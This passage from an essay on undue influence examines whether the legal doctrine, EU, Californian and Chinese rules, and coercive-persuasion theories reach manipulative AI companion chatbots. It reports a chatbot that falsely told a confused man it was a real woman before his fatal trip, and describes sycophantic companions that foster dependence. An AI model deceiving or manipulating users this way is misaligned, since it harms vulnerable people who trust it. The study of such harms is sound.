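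Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, wants to extend the doctrine instead. She argues that courts use it mainly for extremely vulnerable people in close relationships, and so miss digital techniques that steer large numbers of people into contracts they would not otherwise have made. Because these techniques exploit psychological weaknesses that everybody has, people who are not frail can need protection too. But if everyone counts as vulnerable, vulnerability no longer helps courts distinguish the exhausted teacher from the woman with the unfashionable dress. They would have to draw the line by looking at the tactics alone, as they would under Boyle's proposal.

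### Obstacles to using it against software

The biggest obstacle is that the doctrine applies only when there is something a court can undo. A court can return a house or reinstate a teacher, but it can't reverse a belief, a lost friendship or six months of isolation. *Stealing Hearts & Data* (Browning, 2026) describes a retired man named Bue, who had suffered from confusion since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an apartment. He fell on the way to catch a train and died of his injuries three days later. Bue was vulnerable, and the chatbot deceived him about something important, but he had signed nothing and given nothing away, so a court had no transaction to cancel.

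Even when there is a document to challenge, general influence over the person who signed it may not be enough to set it aside. For wills, the Supreme Court of California has required pressure directly on the making of the will and said that general influence, "however strong and controlling", does not suffice. If a user left money to a stranger after a year of absorbing a chatbot's opinions, anyone contesting the will would therefore need evidence that the chatbot had pressed the user to make that bequest. The English presumption is easier to invoke for lifetime gifts, since the judges in Allcard v Skinner inferred influence from Miss Allcard's whole way of life.

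Users do enter into some transactions with chatbots, most obviously subscriptions. When a companion app offers a lonely user a paid upgrade in the middle of an emotional conversation, the timing resembles one of the signs in *Odorizzi*. But the payment is usually small, so English law would treat it more like the birthday present than Pritler's savings. A user who had spent thousands of pounds on a companion would have a better argument.

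Another obstacle is that the cases describe one person dominating another. The *Odorizzi* judges quoted an earlier definition that includes the phrase "supremacy of one mind over another". A chatbot is not a legal person, so a claimant would have to sue the company instead.

Organisations can lose these cases. Odorizzi sued a school district, and the Krishna society was a corporation. Both dealt with the claimant through people, whose words a court could attribute to the organisation. But nobody at a chatbot company chooses or reads most of what the chatbot writes. A claimant would have to argue that the output is the company's own conduct because the company trained the model, decided what to reward and profited from the result.

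That argument seems reasonable, and the presumption could make it easier to prove. The judge in *Hammond* stressed that a court acts to stop people abusing relationships of trust, even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. So a claimant relying on the presumption might not need to prove that anyone at the company meant to manipulate her. But she would have to show that she trusted the company, or that trusting its chatbot counts as trusting the company. Clare Huntington, a law professor who appears in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, argues that regulators should treat AI companionship as a new kind of relationship because people experience it as real. A court that agreed could find trust and dependence in that relationship more readily than in an ordinary sale.

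Courts also have a reason to hesitate before extending the presumption. Judges in Allcard's time adopted it partly because private influence leaves no proof, whereas conversations with a chatbot usually leave a complete written record, so a court could look for the pressure directly. The record would be less helpful in explaining why the model wrote as it did, since only the company knows how it trained the model.

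No court appears to have applied undue influence to a chatbot. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) reports that people who sue over chatbot harms rely mainly on negligence and product liability. Those claims fit injuries better than undue influence does, because they lead to compensation and do not require a transaction.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Lawmakers have meanwhile written rules for AI systems, which apply even where there is no transaction. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely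 to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not any particular technique.

Like California's factors, these conditions cover vulnerability, tactics and a bad outcome, but the EU ban has no equivalent of apparent authority. The word "purposefully" may make the ban hard to apply to sycophancy, because a company could say that its model learned to flatter people from their ratings and that nobody intended it. Article 5(1)(b) also lists few weaknesses, so a lonely or newly bereaved adult might not clearly belong to any of its groups, even if they are very easy to exploit.

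The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities must assess each case individually. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban but are not binding. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory writes that the guidelines also connect the ban with preventing harmful AI-driven advertising. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that penalties took effect on 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

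Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act's ban will do much about long conversations with chatbots. The Act covers harm that builds up over time. But a chatbot might worsen someone's state of mind over months through exchanges that each look insignificant, and a banned technique would be hard to identify in any one of them. A claimant relying on *Odorizzi* would face the same difficulty, because the pressure in that case came in a single visit.

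### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, instead sets duties for companies that offer companion chatbots and does not require anyone to show that a user's will gave way. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), companies must have procedures for detecting and responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They must tell minors that the chatbot is an AI, remind them regularly of this and of the need for a break, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

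The law does little to limit influence on adults in general. A chatbot that flattered a healthy 40-year-old into quitting his job would not obviously breach any of these duties. The same committee came closer to addressing this problem in its analysis of another bill, *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), which concerns pauses during a crisis. It warned that sycophantic companions can create strong attachment and trust, particularly in vulnerable users, and reinforce harmful beliefs.

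### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules come closest to the idea of undue influence. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, providers may not cater to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Providers also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests, or aim to replace social contact or control users' psychology.

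Other articles bar providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Providers must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they may not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. If a provider finds that a user faces a major financial loss or is at risk of suicide, it must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That duty would have been useful to Pritler, whose helpers never brought in anyone from outside.

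China's AI companion rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the ordinary maximum fine at about $15,000, rising to about $30,000 when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. A large company could easily pay either fine, so an order to suspend the service is probably the greater threat. Customer service, question-answering, work and study tools are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules cover a general chatbot that some people use as a confidant.

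*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), by the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪, criticises the definitions and argues that the rules should take account of users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people. The rules specially protect minors and the elderly, so an isolated adult with a mental illness can fall outside the protected categories, much as under the EU ban. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the rules with laws in California and New York. It interprets the American laws as leaving adults to judge their artificial relationships for themselves and intervening mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, and the Chinese draft as treating users as vulnerable within the relationship itself.

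All three jurisdictions rely partly on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Krook considers this inadequate because users can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, and there is some evidence that labels make people trust the system more. Lord Nicholls's remark about legal advice also applies, since a user can understand exactly what a chatbot is and still be unable to decide independently of it.

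## What theories of coercive persuasion say

A judge can find undue influence without explaining how one person takes over another's decisions. Psychiatrists and psychologists have tried to explain this since the 1950s, when a journalist's new word, "brainwashing", and the behaviour of some prisoners of war in Korea made the question urgent.

### Hunter and the prisoners of the Korean War

Edward Hunter's first article on "brainwashing" appeared in the *Miami News* in October 1950. He said that his Chinese informants used the original phrase, *hsi nao*, for what the new Communist government was doing to people's opinions. According to *On ‘modified human agents’*, an article on the neuroscientist John Lilly, Hunter claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists had combined Pavlov's ideas with modern technology to manipulate minds.

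The Korean War seemed to prove Hunter right. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare against North Korea. After the armistice, one British prisoner joined the 21 Americans who refused to go home. Hunter became an authority on brainwashing, and in March 1958 the House Committee on Un-American Activities published a consultation with him under the title *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)*.

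Researchers who studied the methods were much more skeptical of the Pavlov story. Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, called the connection very doubtful and found that prisoners of war had mostly collaborated to survive. Wolff and Hinkle, in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, complained that attempts to define the reporter's term scientifically had only confirmed the public's impression of it. The word also spread well beyond prison camps. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, mentions an American visitor to Moscow who reported that the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth.

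### Lifton on thought reform

Lifton was an Air Force psychiatrist who had examined American prisoners of war on their release. He came to think that the camps in Korea had used a milder version of a programme designed for the Chinese themselves. The Chinese government called this programme *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, which he translated as "thought reform".

To study the full version, he spent 17 months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through reform in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Only five of the Westerners were American, and 13 were missionaries. He usually spent 15 to 20 hours with each of them, often starting within days of their release. The Chinese had left the mainland, often because they had reacted badly to reform, so he heard little from people it had permanently persuaded.

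Lifton describes thought reform in prison as a drama of death and rebirth. One of his main cases is a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent, who had practised in China for 20 years before spending three and a half years in prison. Interrogators accused Vincent of being a spy posing as a doctor. They put him in chains, and his cellmates joined in humiliating "struggle" sessions against him. He began to feel guilty without knowing what he had done, because everyone around him was certain of his guilt. He then had to denounce friends and colleagues, which cut him off from his own past, and he came to fear that he would be completely destroyed.

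After two months the officials suddenly became kind to Vincent. They removed his chains and showed him what kind of confession would satisfy them, and he was grateful enough to help. Prisoners like Vincent usually began by making wild false confessions. They later learned to redescribe real events from "the people's standpoint", so that a casual remark about approaching Communist armies became espionage. In group study they learned to treat other parts of their lives the same way. As they made progress they regained company, comfort and respect, and by the end Vincent was a doctor again, but also a sympathetic student of Chinese Communism.

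Lifton thought the power of the method came from combining force with an appeal to people's enthusiasm and conscience. Force mattered more in the prisons and moral appeals mattered more in the universities. He drew eight criteria from both settings, for judging how far any environment resembles thought reform:

- Milieu control: the authorities control what people hear, read and say, and eventually what they dare to tell themselves. For example, prisoners got no letters and knew that officials would hear about their conversations.
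- Mystical manipulation: leaders arrange experiences that seem to arise spontaneously and to serve a higher purpose. A sect might schedule fasting and chanting, and its members might take the resulting elation for a sign.
- The demand for purity: everything is either good or evil, and people must keep purging themselves of evil. In one of Schein's examples, cellmates treated taking up too much room while asleep as bourgeois selfishness.
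- The cult of confession: people must keep confessing, even to things they have not done. An Italian priest whom Lifton calls Father Luca invented an elaborate conspiracy and came to believe in it.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is both holy and scientifically certain. Someone who doubted the Party's account of history was therefore unscientific as well as immoral.
- Loading the language: stock phrases put an end to thought. The label "bourgeois mentality" was enough to dismiss anyone who wanted to explore other ideas.
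- Doctrine over person: when experience conflicts with the doctrine, experience has to give way. A missionary who remembered helping people had to describe himself as an imperialist.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist. Some political prisoners received a death sentence that officials would carry out after two years unless they made progress in their reform.

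Lifton considered milieu control the most basic of the eight features because the others depend on it. He set no threshold for what counts as thought reform. The more clearly an environment shows these features, the more closely it resembles thought reform, but he warned that many fairly moderate environments show some of them and that no environment is ever completely closed.

### Schein's three stages

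Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked more closely at what happened between prisoners in a cell. Soviet interrogators traditionally kept a prisoner alone. The Chinese put each prisoner in a small group whose other members were further along in their own reform and would advance only if he did. The full account, *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961), divides the process into unfreezing, changing and refreezing.

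Unfreezing weakens whatever holds a person's beliefs in place. Poor food, lost sleep and illness wore the prisoner down physically, and he had no contact with anyone outside who shared his views. Guards called him by a number. When he wore manacles, he needed help eating and using the toilet from the same cellmates who shouted at him to confess. The cellmates also used his own values against him. Few missionaries could object to the ideal of unselfishness, so cellmates asked why the missions had employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys.

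Changing began when the prisoner found a way out of this misery. According to Schein, the prisoner noticed that his cellmates sincerely believed in reform, and he began to identify with one or more of them. He could then see how he might look guilty from their point of view. Innocent letters about a trip through farmland, for example, could have given economic information to the enemy. Each step brought him friendship and advice from people who had tormented him. Having several cellmates made this change more likely, because the prisoner had a better chance of meeting someone like himself and because it is hard to keep believing that everyone else in the room is wrong. Lectures and set reading had little effect on Westerners until this personal change was under way.

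Refreezing makes the new outlook stable. According to a Cult Education Institute article on coercive persuasion, the group rewards approved behaviour with status and small privileges, and treats that behaviour as evidence that a new person has emerged. People who keep behaving as the group wants without obvious force may conclude that they believe in what they are doing. Schein thought the change would last only if it fitted the person's other values and had support from people back home. A released prisoner who returned to sceptical friends would therefore tend to lose the new outlook.

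None of these influences is unique to prisons. People in offices and churches also adopt the views of those they live and work with. Schein emphasised that prisoners could not leave because this made the ordinary influences much stronger. A man who finds a political meeting unbearable can go home, sleep and talk it over with his wife, but the prisoner was with the same accusers day and night for weeks or months. In Schein's words, prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". Force kept them with their persuaders, and the persuasion worked through guilt, friendship and the wish to be accepted.

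### Biderman's chart of coercion

Albert Biderman, a social scientist working for the US Air Force, wanted to know why captured airmen had made false confessions. After interviewing many who had returned, he published a chart of eight methods in 1957, along with the effects each has on a prisoner:

- Isolation removes social support and makes the prisoner depend on the interrogator.
- Monopolisation of perception, for instance in a bare cell, fixes attention on the prisoner's predicament and shuts out everything else.
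- Induced debilitation and exhaustion weaken the ability to resist.
- Threats produce anxiety and despair.
- Occasional indulgences, such as a cigarette, give the prisoner a reason to comply and keep him from getting used to hardship.
- Demonstrating "omnipotence" and "omniscience" makes resistance seem pointless, as when an interrogator pretends to know everything already.
- Degradation makes resisting cost more self-respect than giving in.
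- Enforcing trivial demands builds a habit of obedience.

Biderman's chart does not list beatings. According to the Cult Education Institute article, he found that prisoners were more likely to comply when their captors used little or no physical abuse.

Biderman was explaining compliance, a more modest goal than explaining conversion. An airman could sign a confession to germ warfare without believing it, and an interrogator who wanted a signature did not need to change the airman's politics. This may be why the chart has been easy to apply elsewhere. American military trainers taught from it at Guantánamo Bay in 2002, and writers on domestic violence use it to describe how abusers control their partners. *Perceptions of Psychological Coercion and Human Trafficking in the West Midlands* cites research that found much of the same pattern in trafficking victims' accounts, including isolation,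 growing dependence, and abusers who alternated between charm and threats.

### Singer's conditions for groups without walls

Margaret Singer, an American clinical psychologist, began studying returned prisoners of war at the Walter Reed Army Medical Center in 1953. From the late 1960s she applied what she had learned to new religious movements and therapy groups, whose members had joined voluntarily. Many scholars of religion dispute this extension of the theory.

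In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), which she wrote with the sociologist Janja Lalich, Singer gives six conditions for thought reform:

1. The group keeps people unaware that it is changing them step by step.
2. It controls their surroundings, and especially their time.
3. It creates a sense of powerlessness.
4. It uses rewards, punishments and experiences to suppress behaviour that belongs to their old identity.
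5. It uses the same means to teach them its beliefs and approved behaviour.
6. It maintains a closed system of logic and an authoritarian structure, so that any criticism shows a fault in the critic.

The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church, whose Northern California branch is a good example. According to the Cult Education Institute article, recruiters typically denied at first that their programme was connected with the church. They took newcomers to a remote rural site, accompanied them everywhere, showed them unfailing affection, and kept them from talking to other newcomers who might share their doubts. Group exercises brought out each person's failures and disappointments, and the recruiters then offered a mission to save the world as the answer. They later told those who had responded well about the connection with the church.

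Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe thought that such groups could do more psychological damage than the Chinese programmes. In *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, they distinguish criticising someone's political and social views, which are relatively peripheral, from undermining their emotional stability and basic sense of worth. Synanon, an American drug treatment programme that became a closed community, did the latter in group sessions where members attacked one another over their childhood and sexual experiences as well as their current behaviour.

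Because these groups have no guards, they rely heavily on members not knowing what other members think. Each person sees their doubts as a personal failing and hides them, so everyone seems convinced. In one case in the Cult Education Institute article, the leaders of a large therapy organisation lost control of a meeting at which several hundred clients began to talk openly about how the organisation had abused and exploited them. Once the clients discovered how many others felt the same, they rebelled and the organisation collapsed.

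### Hassan's BITE model and influence continuum

Steven Hassan is an American counsellor and a former member of the Unification Church. His BITE model, set out in Freedom of Mind's *Undoing Undue Influence and the BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, groups the methods of controlling groups under four headings:

- Behaviour: leaders regulate matters such as sleep, money, clothing and sexual relationships, and members need permission for major decisions.
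- Information: leaders lie, discourage outside sources and former members, and may keep track of people through their phones.
- Thought: members learn to see the world in black and white, and to stop doubts by chanting, praying or repeating slogans.
- Emotion: leaders alternate lavish praise with condemnation, and teach members to expect disaster if they leave.

Hassan holds that the four kinds of control together replace a person's authentic identity with one made in the image of the group or its leader. The model does not require a large organisation, because the leader can also be an abusive husband or parent. Members do not have to live together either. He writes that people under this sort of control may live in their own homes with a spouse and children and work nine to five.

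The model is easy to use, but it is also easy to apply too broadly. The list for behaviour alone has 25 entries, from rules about hairstyles to murder, and Hassan doesn't say how many must apply. He looks at whether the overall effect is to promote dependence and obedience. A strict monastery regulates diet, dress and sleep, and its monks chant and pray, so it would match many entries even if every monk had joined with full knowledge and were free to leave. Hassan uses "undue influence" for any persuasion that overcomes someone's free will and judgment, while California's statute also requires an unfair result.

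Hassan's influence continuum, which runs from healthy influence to destructive control, partly deals with the problem of the monastery. At the healthy end, people know what they are joining, can question those in charge, keep their own personalities and are free to leave. At the destructive end, leaders deceive recruits, demand obedience and allow no legitimate reason for leaving. A practice such as meditation can belong at either end. Placing a real group on the continuum takes judgment, because Hassan gives no scale of measurement.

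### What the theories have in common

All five writers treat control over a person's surroundings as central. Someone who hears only one side cannot easily test it, and someone who has lost other relationships has more to lose by disagreeing. All but Biderman also describe a closed system of explanation, in which doubt counts as evidence that the doubter needs reform. Together with an attack on the person's old identity, this leaves people unsure of their own judgment and dependent on the group to tell them how they are doing.

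The table compares the conditions each theory requires. Of the five writers, only Singer set out her conditions as requirements, so the entries for the other four are based on how much of each writer's explanation would fail without the condition. "Contributes" means that the condition plays a role in the explanation, but the explanation would still hold without it.

| Condition | Lifton | Schein | Biderman | Singer | Hassan |
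|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of surroundings and information | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Isolation from outside support | Contributes | Essential | Essential | Contributes | Contributes |
| Dependence or powerlessness | Contributes | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Closed system of explanation | Essential | Essential | Not required | Essential | Essential |
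| Attack on the old identity | Essential | Essential | Contributes | Essential | Essential |
| Pressure from a group of peers | Contributes | Essential | Not required | Contributes | Contributes |
| Person unaware of being changed | Not required | Not required | Not required | Essential | Contributes |
| Physical confinement | Not required | Essential unless something else prevents escape | Assumed | Not required | Not required |

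### Where they disagree

Singer's first condition, secrecy, would exclude the cases the theory began with. Vincent knew that his captors meant to change his mind, because they told him so every day. Lifton notes that the Chinese authorities saw no need to hide their control of communication. The prisons combined coercion with persuasion, whereas a group that hides its purpose from recruits manipulates them. Singer may have needed secrecy to explain why people stay when, unlike prisoners, they are free to leave.

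The biggest disagreement is over physical confinement. Biderman studied only captives, and most of his methods assume someone who controls the prisoner's food, sleep and company. But Lifton's Chinese subjects had gone through reform in universities, and many students had sought places at the revolutionary university that he called the hard core of the whole movement. He also concluded that reform worked much better on Chinese citizens than on Western prisoners. On this evidence, confinement is unnecessary and may even make reform less effective, since people who can see the force used on them can easily attribute what they are saying to it.

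However, those students were not free in the ordinary sense. Schein reports that recruiters used methods ranging from promises of a bright future to virtual conscription, and that students who resisted could be sent to "reform through labor", which people saw as little better than slavery. Party members who refused to take part in an earlier campaign of self-criticism faced expulsion. Because the state could punish people almost anywhere they went, even a university without a fence could be very hard to leave. Lifton's evidence therefore shows that reform can work without a cell, but it is much weaker evidence about people who can leave without being punished.

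Singer and Hassan apply the theory to people who are physically free to leave. A member of a closed community may have given it all her savings and have no friends outside, which makes leaving hard even though nobody will stop her. Hassan goes further and includes people with their own homes and jobs, who may stay only out of fear or attachment. This makes the theory relevant to many more situations but harder to apply. Anyone can see guards and locked doors, but it is difficult to tell a frightened member from a devoted one when both may stay for years and insist that they want to be there.

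## How well coercive persuasion is supported

Theories of coercive persuasion make three claims. The first is that people who control a captive or a group member can make him comply, which means saying and doing what they want. The second is that they can change his beliefs against his will, and the third is that the new beliefs last after he gets away. The evidence for compliance is by far the strongest, and someone can accept that claim without accepting the other two.

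### Compliance in captivity

In Korea, Colonel Schwable and the other captured airmen confessed to germ warfare they had not carried out, and many ordinary prisoners cooperated in smaller ways. The psychologist Julius Segal, who studied returned Army prisoners for a 1956 report, classed about 15% as collaborators and 5% as active resisters. The other 80% had done little of either.

Captors don't need any special technique to make prisoners comply. Hunger, isolation and threats do much to make them comply, and Milgram's experimenters got many people to obey without locking anyone up. The US Army reported in 1956 that its research had found no conclusively documented case of an American prisoner being "brainwashed" in Korea. The Army was not neutral, because it had been prosecuting some returned prisoners for collaboration, and brainwashing would have given them an excuse. But its conclusion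 fits the other evidence, since most of what the prisoners did makes sense as an attempt to survive.

### Belief change in captivity

About 4,400 American prisoners went home from Korea and 21 refused, or roughly one in 200. Refusing to go home is a poor measure of what someone believes, so even those 21 may not all have been converts to Communism. Some had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment at home, and Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, later said he had wanted to get away from racial discrimination. More than 14,000 Chinese prisoners refused to go back to China, and Americans generally took this as a free choice, although anti-Communist prisoners had used violence in the camps to influence it.

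Interviews come closer to measuring belief, but the samples were very small. The American sociologist James Richardson is one of the theory's main critics. His *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions* (1993) points out that Schein's original work drew on 15 American civilians who had returned from Chinese prisons, and that Lifton gave detailed information on only 11 of his 40 subjects. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion, writes in the online magazine Bitter Winter that only two of those 40 kept a favourable attitude to Communism after their release. Fifteen of the 40 were Chinese people who had already left the mainland, so it is fairer to count only the 25 Westerners. Two in 25 is a low conversion rate for a method so widely feared, but it is still well above the rate among the soldiers, who had gone through a milder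 version.

The American case of Patricia Hearst looks the most like conversion by force. Hassan's doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2020), recounts how the Symbionese Liberation Army, a fringe political group, kidnapped her in February 1974, locked her in a closet, sexually abused her and indoctrinated her for weeks. She took the name Tania and helped rob a bank. A jury convicted her, President Carter commuted her sentence, and President Clinton later pardoned her. Even if everything Hearst said about her treatment is true, it doesn't establish whether she came to believe in the group's cause or went along because she thought its members would otherwise kill her.

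An experiment could in principle separate the two, but no ethics committee would allow it. The CIA's MKUltra researchers ran unethical experiments, but John Marks reported in *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979) that they never found a reliable way to brainwash anyone, because their experiments kept ending in amnesia or catatonia.

Captivity has probably changed some people's beliefs, including those of Lifton's Dr Vincent. It seems to have done so for only a small minority of captives, and nobody knows how many of them would have found the ideas attractive anyway.

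### Recruits who could leave

In the 1970s the argument moved to new religious movements, because parents wanted to know why their adult children had joined. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap members and hold them until they gave up their faith. This might have looked like a rescue if the groups had overpowered their recruits, but it was a serious crime against the recruits if they had simply changed their minds.

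Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied how people joined the Unification Church. A member had suggested the research because he worried that another sociologist was relying on the press and a disaffected former member. Barker negotiated for about two years before she began, and insisted on independent funding and a full membership list so that she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. According to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, she also collected questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 people who applied to attend.

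Barker's best-known result comes from following more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book on the study in The Spectator (1984) reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed.

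In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter reported a similar result for 104 potential recruits in the United States. He tested them at several points during a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. The joiners accepted the church's beliefs no more strongly than late dropouts and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This fits Schein's view that outside support protects existing beliefs, but the comparison rests on only about nine joiners.

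Defenders of the theory reply that 4% is a remarkably high recruitment rate for one short workshop. They say that only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and that those people then went home to their jobs and families. The comparison is shaky, because Barker's guests had already agreed to stay with the group, which most people would never do. Defenders also argue that recruitment can be coercive even if most people don't join. That protects the theory from Barker's figures, but if the theory is compatible with any number of people walking away, recruitment figures can't support it either.

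London may also have been an easy test for the sceptics, because the church's Northern California branch, which hid its identity from newcomers, had a reputation for recruiting more systematically and effectively. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop at one of that branch's camps under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing techniques and didn't find them, but she was struck by how well the members' subtle methods of socialisation worked on her. Her account is only one person's impression of a weekend, but it suggests that a group can influence people a good deal without prison-like conditions.

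Richardson thinks that critics of new religions ignore how often membership helps people. *The "Moonies"* (1979), another of Galanter's studies, found that 237 members felt better after their conversion and remembered more distress before it. They may have exaggerated the improvement, because the group had taught them to see their old lives as lost, and even a real improvement wouldn't show that they hadn't been deceived.

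Former members' memories have the opposite problem. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, found that supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members and relied heavily on deprogrammed former members, who condemned their groups considerably more than those who had left on their own. Richardson adds that deprogrammers taught the theory to the people they held, who then supplied evidence for it. The bias may not be universal, since Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, cite a study of 101 Spanish former members in which how people had left made no difference to how much abuse they reported.

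There is strong evidence against the existence of any technique that works on nearly everyone who is free to leave. The evidence does not rule out a strong effect on a few people, but no study has shown that those people joined against their will.

### The task force and the courts

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) asked Margaret Singer to chair a task force, known as DIMPAC, on "deceptive and indirect" methods of persuasion and control. Its final report, finished in November 1986, concluded that cults and some large commercial self-improvement courses used such methods and had seriously harmed thousands of people. In May 1987 an APA board refused to endorse the report, saying it lacked "scientific rigor" and an "evenhanded critical approach". The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though critics of the theory often describe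 its decision as the APA's rejection of brainwashing.

The psychologist Dick Anthony probably made the most damaging objection to Singer's work. Singer presented her work as a continuation of Lifton and Schein's, but Anthony argued that she had changed their theory. Lifton and Schein described people under severe pressure who still made choices, which he called "soft determinism". On his reading, Singer and Ofshe described techniques that could turn almost anyone into a robot, which he called "hard determinism". Richardson agrees, and adds that Lifton and Schein were uncomfortable applying their work to groups that don't use force. The small size of the groups also counts against hard determinism, since the Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members.

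Anthony is right that Schein's explanation depends on the prisoner being unable to leave, so applying it to a weekend workshop requires new evidence. But the "robots" description is partly a caricature. Singer's defenders say no responsible supporter ever claimed the methods work on everybody.

Both sides of the brainwashing debate had interests in the outcome. Singer and others testified for former members in lawsuits, and scholars who doubted brainwashing testified too. Some academics accepted the Unification Church's hospitality at conferences it sponsored, and Barker defended the practice in print.

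David Molko, a recent law graduate, and Tracy Leal, a student, sued the Unification Church because its recruiters had denied any connection with it. The church replied that both had learned the truth before they became full members. Molko and Leal answered that by then coercive persuasion had left them unable to decide freely. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the Supreme Court of California noted that experts disagreed about whether this was possible, and decided that a jury should hear the fraud claims. It also let Molko try to recover a $6,000 gift on the ground of undue influence. The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the theory was true.

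Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal court in the same state ruled the other way. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, wanted to plead insanity, claiming that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him, and he called Singer and Ofshe as experts. Judge Lowell Jensen excluded their evidence about religious cults because the theories were "not sufficiently established". The legal test was whether specialists generally accepted them. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the theories had little support among specialists in 1990, but weaker evidence that they were false.

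The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concerned different kinds of claims. Molko and Leal could identify a lie that had brought them to the camp, and they sought compensation for it. Fishman wanted a court to excuse his crimes because of a mental state that only the disputed theory could explain.

### Zablocki and the cost of leaving

In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed that brainwashing explains how some groups keep committed members, and has little to do with how they recruit. He thought both sides had been arguing about the wrong stage. On his account, the group makes a member feel she would lose so much by leaving that she stays even when she is miserable and free to go.

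Hassan distinguishes two sorts of consequences of leaving a group. Some are real, as when relatives in the group refuse to speak to a member who leaves, or when she loses her job. Others are only imagined, as when she fears that she will go insane or that demons will possess her. The real consequences are close to ordinary coercion, because the group is threatening a penalty. Only the imagined ones require a theory about how groups change minds.

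Barker's finding that 90% never joined does not contradict Zablocki's view, and one of Galanter's later studies seems to support it. *"Moonies" get married* (1986) followed 305 long-standing members who were engaged. Three years later, 95% were still active in the church, and 85% had married partners their leader had chosen. Their well-being was below that of the general population, and their ties to the group apparently made up for the distress of these marriages. Langone notes in *Research on Destructive Cults* that only 66% completed the questionnaire, and suspects that unhappy members were less likely to return it.

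However, people who let a religious leader choose their spouse are already among his most devoted followers, so almost any theory would predict they would stay. A better test would compare them with equally devoted people in a group that does not frighten its members about leaving, such as a monastic order that lets monks go on good terms. Zablocki also has to explain why most of Barker's joiners left within two years. If he says the church had not yet fully brainwashed them, he needs a way to recognise a fully brainwashed member that does not depend on whether she stays.

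Zablocki believed that his field had blacklisted the idea. He counted no articles supporting it in the two leading journals on the sociology of religion, and more than 100 in other journals. That pattern could come from prejudice or from reviewers rejecting weak papers. His version of the idea is easier to defend than Singer's because it claims less. It explains why people stay in a group, and fear can keep someone there for years even if they don't believe what the group teaches.

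### Measuring control and abuse in groups

In his dissertation, Hassan tried to give his BITE model a scientific basis. He wrote 132 statements about controlling groups, such as "Asking critical questions was viewed as rebellious", and asked people how often each had been true of their group. He advertised the survey on his own websites and social media pages and in online forums for former members, and collected 1,044 responses in less than two weeks. About 83% of respondents said they had left a high-control group, and 4% said they were still in one.

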